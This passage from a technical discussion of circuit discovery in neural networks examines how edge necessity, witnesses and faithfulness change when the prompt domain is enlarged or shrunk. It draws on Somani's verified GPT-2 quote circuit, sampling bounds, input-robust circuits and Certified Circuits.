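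Shrinking the input domain can make a necessary edge unnecessary. In the two-input example, if $x_2$ is always 0, the domain contains only (0,0) and (1,0), and edge $c$ carries zero on both. Its only witness, (1,1), is outside this domain, so $c$ is unnecessary there. Edge $a$ alone makes the same decisions as the whole network on this domain, with scores of −0.5 on (0,0) and 1.5 on (1,0). The input (1,0) is a witness for $a$ in that one-edge circuit.

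| Claim about a fixed circuit | On a larger domain | On a smaller domain |
|---|---|---|
| An edge has a witness | still true | may become false |
| An edge has no witness | may become false | still true |
| The circuit matches the program or the full model | may become false | still true |
| The circuit is locally minimal | may become false | may become false |

A circuit that is locally minimal on one domain may not be so on a smaller or larger one, because local minimality requires the circuit to be faithful and every edge to have a witness. The circuit $\{a, c\}$ is locally minimal on all four inputs, but $c$ has no witness on the smaller domain where $x_2$ is always 0. The circuit $\{a\}$ is locally minimal on that smaller domain but gives the wrong answer on (1,1).

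Mean ablation is an exception if the researcher recalculates the mean on the larger domain, because that changes the test. For instance, adding six prompts in which $x_1$ is 0 would lower the mean of edge $a$ from 1 to 0.4, and $a$ would lose both witnesses, as in the earlier example. Keeping the original mean avoids this. Zero ablation doesn't have this problem, and a witness pair under resampling remains valid because both of its inputs are still in the domain.

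A larger domain may also need more candidate tokens. If quote closing also covers strings that open with a backtick, the candidates must include the backtick, and the old witnesses need checking again.

### When the circuit stops matching

An edge can remain necessary to a circuit that no longer explains the network's behaviour. On all four inputs, $a$ still has its witness in the circuit $\{a\}$, so the proof that $a$ is necessary to that circuit still holds. But the circuit outputs A on (1,1), where the full network outputs B.

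The natural repair is to add edges, but the earlier necessity results may not hold for the new circuit. Edge $a$ keeps its witness if the repair adds only $c$, but loses it if the repair also adds $b$, which is a backup for $a$. Necessity is therefore guaranteed to carry over to a larger domain only if the circuit stays the same.

Before building the verified quote circuit, Somani had to repeatedly extract new circuits from the GPT-2-scale model, searching for ones that closed quotes and brackets without error. In each round, Somani tested the chosen circuit on prompts that had not been used to choose it, then added those prompts to the development data for the next round.

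| Round | Prompts available for choosing the circuits | New prompts | Bracket circuit correct | Quote circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 247 | 256 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 255 | 256 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 512 | 511 |

In rounds A and B, the bracket circuit was perfect on the development prompts but failed on new ones. For round C, Somani changed the selection rule to favour the circuit with the largest margin on its worst prompt, and then the one with the fewest edges. The resulting bracket circuit passed, but it had 340 edges and included all 144 attention heads, so it hardly narrowed down which parts of the model matter. The quote circuit had only 17 edges and missed one prompt.

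The quote results also show that a circuit can pass a test of a few hundred prompts and still make rare errors. If a circuit errs on one prompt in 512, a random sample of 256 prompts contains no errors about 60% of the time. The bracket circuit made no errors on 512 prompts, but it could have a similar error rate, since a circuit with that rate would pass the same test about 37% of the time.

The two tasks require almost the same algorithm, which is to find the opening mark and copy its type to the end. Since the tasks are about equally complex, Somani concludes that the difference in circuit size comes from how this model distributes the two behaviours. That seems plausible, although the circuits also depend on the search method.

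Somani then stopped trying to find a circuit that would pass on unseen prompts. He combined the 768 development prompts and 512 test prompts from the last round into the 1,280-prompt domain of the verified circuit. The program synthesis, calibration, extraction and proofs all used these prompts, so none were left for an independent test. Somani claims nothing about prompts outside this domain.

Somani records a solver counterexample to the equivalence claim that lies outside the bounded domain. It comes from an older set of synthetic inputs, each at most three tokens long. Adding that input to the domain would make the equivalence claim false, but it would not remove any of the 640 witnesses for each edge, so all three edges would still be necessary.

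### How much a change of prompts matters

How much faithfulness a circuit loses on new prompts depends on how they differ from the old ones. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-2 circuits on several versions of the Mary-and-John task. A circuit found by attribution patching on ordinary two-person prompts had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those prompts, −0.41 on a version with filler and −0.62 on a version with three people. But at 0.07, the circuit was already a poor explanation before the prompts changed. A circuit found on the filler version scored 0.33 on the ordinary prompts, higher than the circuit found on the ordinary prompts themselves, so matching the discovery prompts to the test prompts doesn't always produce a more faithful circuit.

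*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits worked nearly as well when switched between rare and common tokens. Searches on rare tokens produced larger circuits, but edges found only for tokens of one frequency generally also improved performance on tokens of other frequencies. Circuits may still have a small advantage on the tokens they were found on, because the test could reliably detect only advantages of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

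The same study checked that its method could find a real difference. Small transformers learned to copy from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorized answer after another. Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the circuit search also found circuits that differed in both structure and function. The result for rare and common tokens is therefore probably not just due to an insensitive test.

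A high faithfulness score during discovery also does not reliably predict which circuit will work on new prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran circuit searches with 30 random seeds per task and 100 prompts per seed, which gave several circuits to choose from. When two circuits were the same size, the one with the higher faithfulness score sometimes performed worse on held-out prompts. For one search method under zero ablation, choosing by faithfulness in these misranked pairs lowered held-out performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. That average excludes correctly ranked pairs, so it does not measure how often misranking occurs.

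When studying necessity, a poorly chosen circuit is a bigger problem than a missing witness. Running more prompts may produce the witness, but if the circuit performs poorly on those prompts, proving that each of its edges is necessary is of little use.

### Repeated prompts

The dataset for Somani's GPT-2-scale pilot had 128 rows but only 16 different prompts, each repeated eight times. Both pilot circuits looked perfect on it. Somani kept the records but doesn't count them as evidence of generalization.

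Duplicate prompts can't create or remove necessity under zero ablation, because whether a prompt is a witness doesn't depend on how often it appears. But they inflate witness counts, so an edge with one distinct witness in the pilot data would seem to have eight. The fraction of witnesses would still be right, at 8/128 = 1/16, because every prompt appeared equally often. Uneven repetition would have made both the fraction and any mean used for ablation wrong.

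Near-duplicates are harder to detect. Two prompts that differ only in a name count as distinct, but a circuit that ignores the name computes the same thing on both. The verified quote circuit's 1,280 prompts are all distinct. For each one, Somani calculated how far every coordinate of the final vector can change before the decision could flip. This distance ranges from 0.015 to 0.036, so the prompts don't all reduce to two cases for the circuit, though it may still treat many of them alike.

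### What a random sample rules out

If the prompts are independent random draws from a stated distribution, finding no witness puts an upper bound on how common witnesses are. Let $p$ be the probability that a random prompt is a witness for $e$. The probability of seeing none in $n$ draws is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest $p$ that the sample doesn't rule out at 95% confidence:

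$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For $n = 1{,}280$ the bound is 0.23%. An edge that matters on one prompt in a thousand would still have no witnesses in 28% of samples this size. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million draws.

Repetition weakens the bound because only independent draws count. The bound would be 2.3% with 128 independent draws, but about 17% with the pilot's 16 distinct prompts, even if those 16 had been a random sample.

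The bound also applies to only one edge at a time. To be 95% confident about all the apparently idle edges in a group of 400, one can divide the 5% error rate by 400, which raises the bound from about $3/n$ to $9/n$, or 0.70% for 1,280 draws.

The draws must also be fresh, because if a search dropped an edge after finding that its removal changed nothing on a set of prompts, those prompts can't serve as an independent test of that edge. Somani avoids this problem by using each test set only once. But a fixed procedure generated the prompts, so the $3/n$ bound would apply to those rounds only if the new prompts behaved like random draws from the population of interest.

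Even a valid bound doesn't apply to inputs outside the sampled distribution. Testing a million sentences from one Mary-and-John template could show that an edge matters very rarely, if ever, in that template, yet the edge might matter in every sentence of another template. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found large failures in published circuits on inputs from the original tasks, and they expect worse failures on untested or slightly shifted inputs.

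### From listed images to a continuous region

Enlargement can also mean filling in the space around listed inputs. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit input-robust if it stays close to the full model throughout such a region:

$$\forall z \in Z:\quad \lVert f_C(z \mid \bar C = \alpha) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta.$$

Here $Z$ contains every image within a small distance of one of the listed images, and $\alpha$, which was zero in these experiments, is a fixed replacement for the components outside the circuit. This test varies the image while keeping the replacements fixed, the reverse of the patching-robustness test described earlier.

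The experiments compared sampled circuits, chosen by checking three images at a time, with circuits certified throughout the region around those images. The verifier then tested both kinds of finished circuit on the whole region.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that passed | Average size, sampled and certified | Components in the network | Average search time, sampled and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
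| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 72 | 0.23 s and 50 min |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 48 | 0.11 s and 17 min |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 31 | 0.31 s and 10 min |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 8 | 0.01 s and 3 min |

Every certified circuit passed, as the search guaranteed, but 53.5 to 90.5% of the sampled circuits failed on inputs very close to images on which they had been acceptable. These percentages exclude the 1 to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time. They can't be used to rank the datasets, because each dataset had its own limit on pixel changes and only CIFAR-10 and MNIST shared a tolerance.

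These failures are mismatches between the circuit and the model. If removing a neuron changes a circuit's decision on one of the three listed images, that image is also in the region, so the neuron remains necessary to that circuit over the enlarged domain. Here, as with $\{a\}$, enlarging the domain therefore usually preserves the witnesses but not the faithfulness. A failure can be mild, though, because it need not change the decision.

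The results depend heavily on the size of the region. On MNIST, 46.0% of the sampled circuits passed when each pixel could change by 0.005, and none passed at 0.05. The certified circuits grew from an average of 14.5 neurons to 28.8, out of 31. On TaxiNet, they grew to 7.9 of 8 filters in the largest region. Like Somani's 340-edge bracket circuit, these circuits pass a demanding test by keeping almost every component.

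The certified MNIST circuits contained most of the neurons in the sampled ones at every region size. In the smallest region, the two circuits shared about 90% of their combined set of neurons. In the largest, this share fell to around half, mainly because the certified circuits had grown. Most of the difference therefore came from sampling missing neurons that the larger domain required.

### Changing the dataset that produced the circuit

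The tests so far hold the circuit fixed and change its inputs. Another concern is that a slightly different dataset would have produced a different circuit in the first place. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, describe a way to limit this, and it works with any circuit-search algorithm:

1. Make many smaller datasets by deleting each example at random with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
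2. Run the search on each one and record which components it selects.
3. Keep a component if the search selects it in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs, and exclude it if the search rejects it in more than $\tau$.
4. Abstain on the rest, which also leaves them out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers any dataset within $r$ edits of the original, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. If a run happens to delete every example affected by the edits, the search receives the same data either way. This happens with probability at least $p_{\text{del}}^r$, so the edits can change a component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$. A share above $\tau$ therefore stays above one half as long as $p_{\text{del}}^r \ge 1.5 - \tau$, which gives

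$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

The vision experiments used $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which give $r = 1$. Anani and colleagues report radii of up to 59. With the same $\tau$, a radius of 59 would require deleting about 99% of the examples in each run, which is practical only for large datasets.

The formula guarantees only that a certified edge keeps a majority of the votes. Anani and colleagues make the stronger claim that the certified circuit itself doesn't change, which doesn't follow. Suppose a search selects an edge whenever its data include at least one of six particular prompts. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, it selects the edge in 95.3% of runs, just enough to certify it. Removing one of the six prompts lowers the share to 92.2%, so the method abstains and the edge drops out of the circuit.

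On three language tasks with GPT-2 small, the method's certified circuits had 38 to 75% fewer edges than those found by the ordinary search, and they still answered every in-distribution test prompt correctly. Because the runs could share stored results, 1,000 of them took only about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search.

The largest accuracy gains are harder to interpret. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen to be difficult, certified circuits scored 94%, ordinary circuits 60% and the full model 7%. But each circuit was extracted for one class and tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. With accuracy so far above the model's, the certified circuits can't be reproducing its decisions. They may have isolated useful evidence about the class, or may simply be biased towards it.

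A stable component isn't always necessary. A search can select an edge in every run because its average effect is large, even though removing the edge never changes a decision. If edges $a$ and $b$ are redundant with each other, and the search keeps $a$ in half its runs and $b$ in the other half, the method abstains on both. The certified circuit then contains only $c$ and answers B on every input, even though the task needs either $a$ or $b$.

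### Whether bounded claims are trivial

Somani argues that a proof about 1,280 listed prompts is useful even though a lookup table could also answer all of them correctly. Somani concedes that enumeration is enough to compare decisions on the list, but says verification adds witnesses for each edge, exact checks of invariance, guarantees about continuous changes, explicit counterexamples and a traceable route from the model's weights to exact arithmetic. In Somani's view, the result is a precise certificate for one circuit on one domain and provides no evidence about longer or different inputs.

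The reply is only partly convincing. Enumeration could also supply the witnesses and the invariance checks. The continuous guarantee covers changes to the circuit's internal vector around the same 1,280 prompts, so it doesn't add any new prompts.

The comparison with a lookup table also doesn't fit, at least for the calibration. Somani first trained only two numbers, one gain for each of the two program heads then in the circuit. This was enough for a perfect score on all 1,280 prompts, and two gains can't store 1,280 separate answers. The final version trained many more parameters, and Somani chose it because it predicted ordinary text slightly better. The choice of edges and programs could still have overfit, because it used the same prompts.

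The objection is weaker for the very small model because each task, as defined, has only 128 possible inputs. A proof over all of them covers every case, but it does not extend to longer sequences.

GPT-2 is small enough that the list of prompts could have been much longer. Folding takes about 0.04 seconds per prompt, so a million prompts would take roughly 11 hours. A smaller test would run the finished three-edge circuit on 1,280 new prompts drawn at random from a stated distribution. If the circuit made no errors, its error rate on that distribution would be below 0.23% with 95% confidence. If it made even one, the equivalence claim would fail on the larger domain, but the witnesses for the edges would remain valid.
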